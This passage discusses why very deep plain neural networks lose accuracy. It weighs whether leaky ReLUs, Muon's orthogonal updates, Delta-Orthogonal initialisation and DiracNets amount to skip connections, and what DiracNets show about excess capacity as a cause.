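The formula gives 0.93 for the slope of 0.57, so at the start of training the 100-layer plain network treats the similarity of images as a ResNet with very strong skip connections would. The leaky ReLU that Oyedotun and colleagues use has a slope of 0.3, which would give 0.74, although their networks also have batch normalisation, which the formula leaves out. By this measure, their fix contains a weaker version of what they object to.

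Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, extends the idea to optimisers. Muon replaces each update of a weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any signal. Huang argues that adding this matrix to the weights therefore works like adding a skip connection. In a two-layer linear network, training the first layer with Muon instead of SGD cut the steps needed from 13,054 to 11,535. Huang offers the comparison with skip connections as an analogy, and two-layer linear networks are very different from the deep plain networks in dispute.

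If any orthogonal matrix counts as a skip connection, then the Delta-Orthogonal initial weights of Xiao and colleagues contain one too, as does almost every fix that works. The objection then amounts to little more than the point that deep networks need some way to preserve their signals. It still matters for whether a strictly hierarchical network, in which every layer builds only on the one before, can compete with a ResNet, but much less for what causes the accuracy loss. A DiracNet can represent the same functions as the plain network it replaces, with practically the same number of weights, so its recovery of accuracy at 100 layers is evidence against excess capacity as the cause, whether or not one calls the identity kernel a skip connection.
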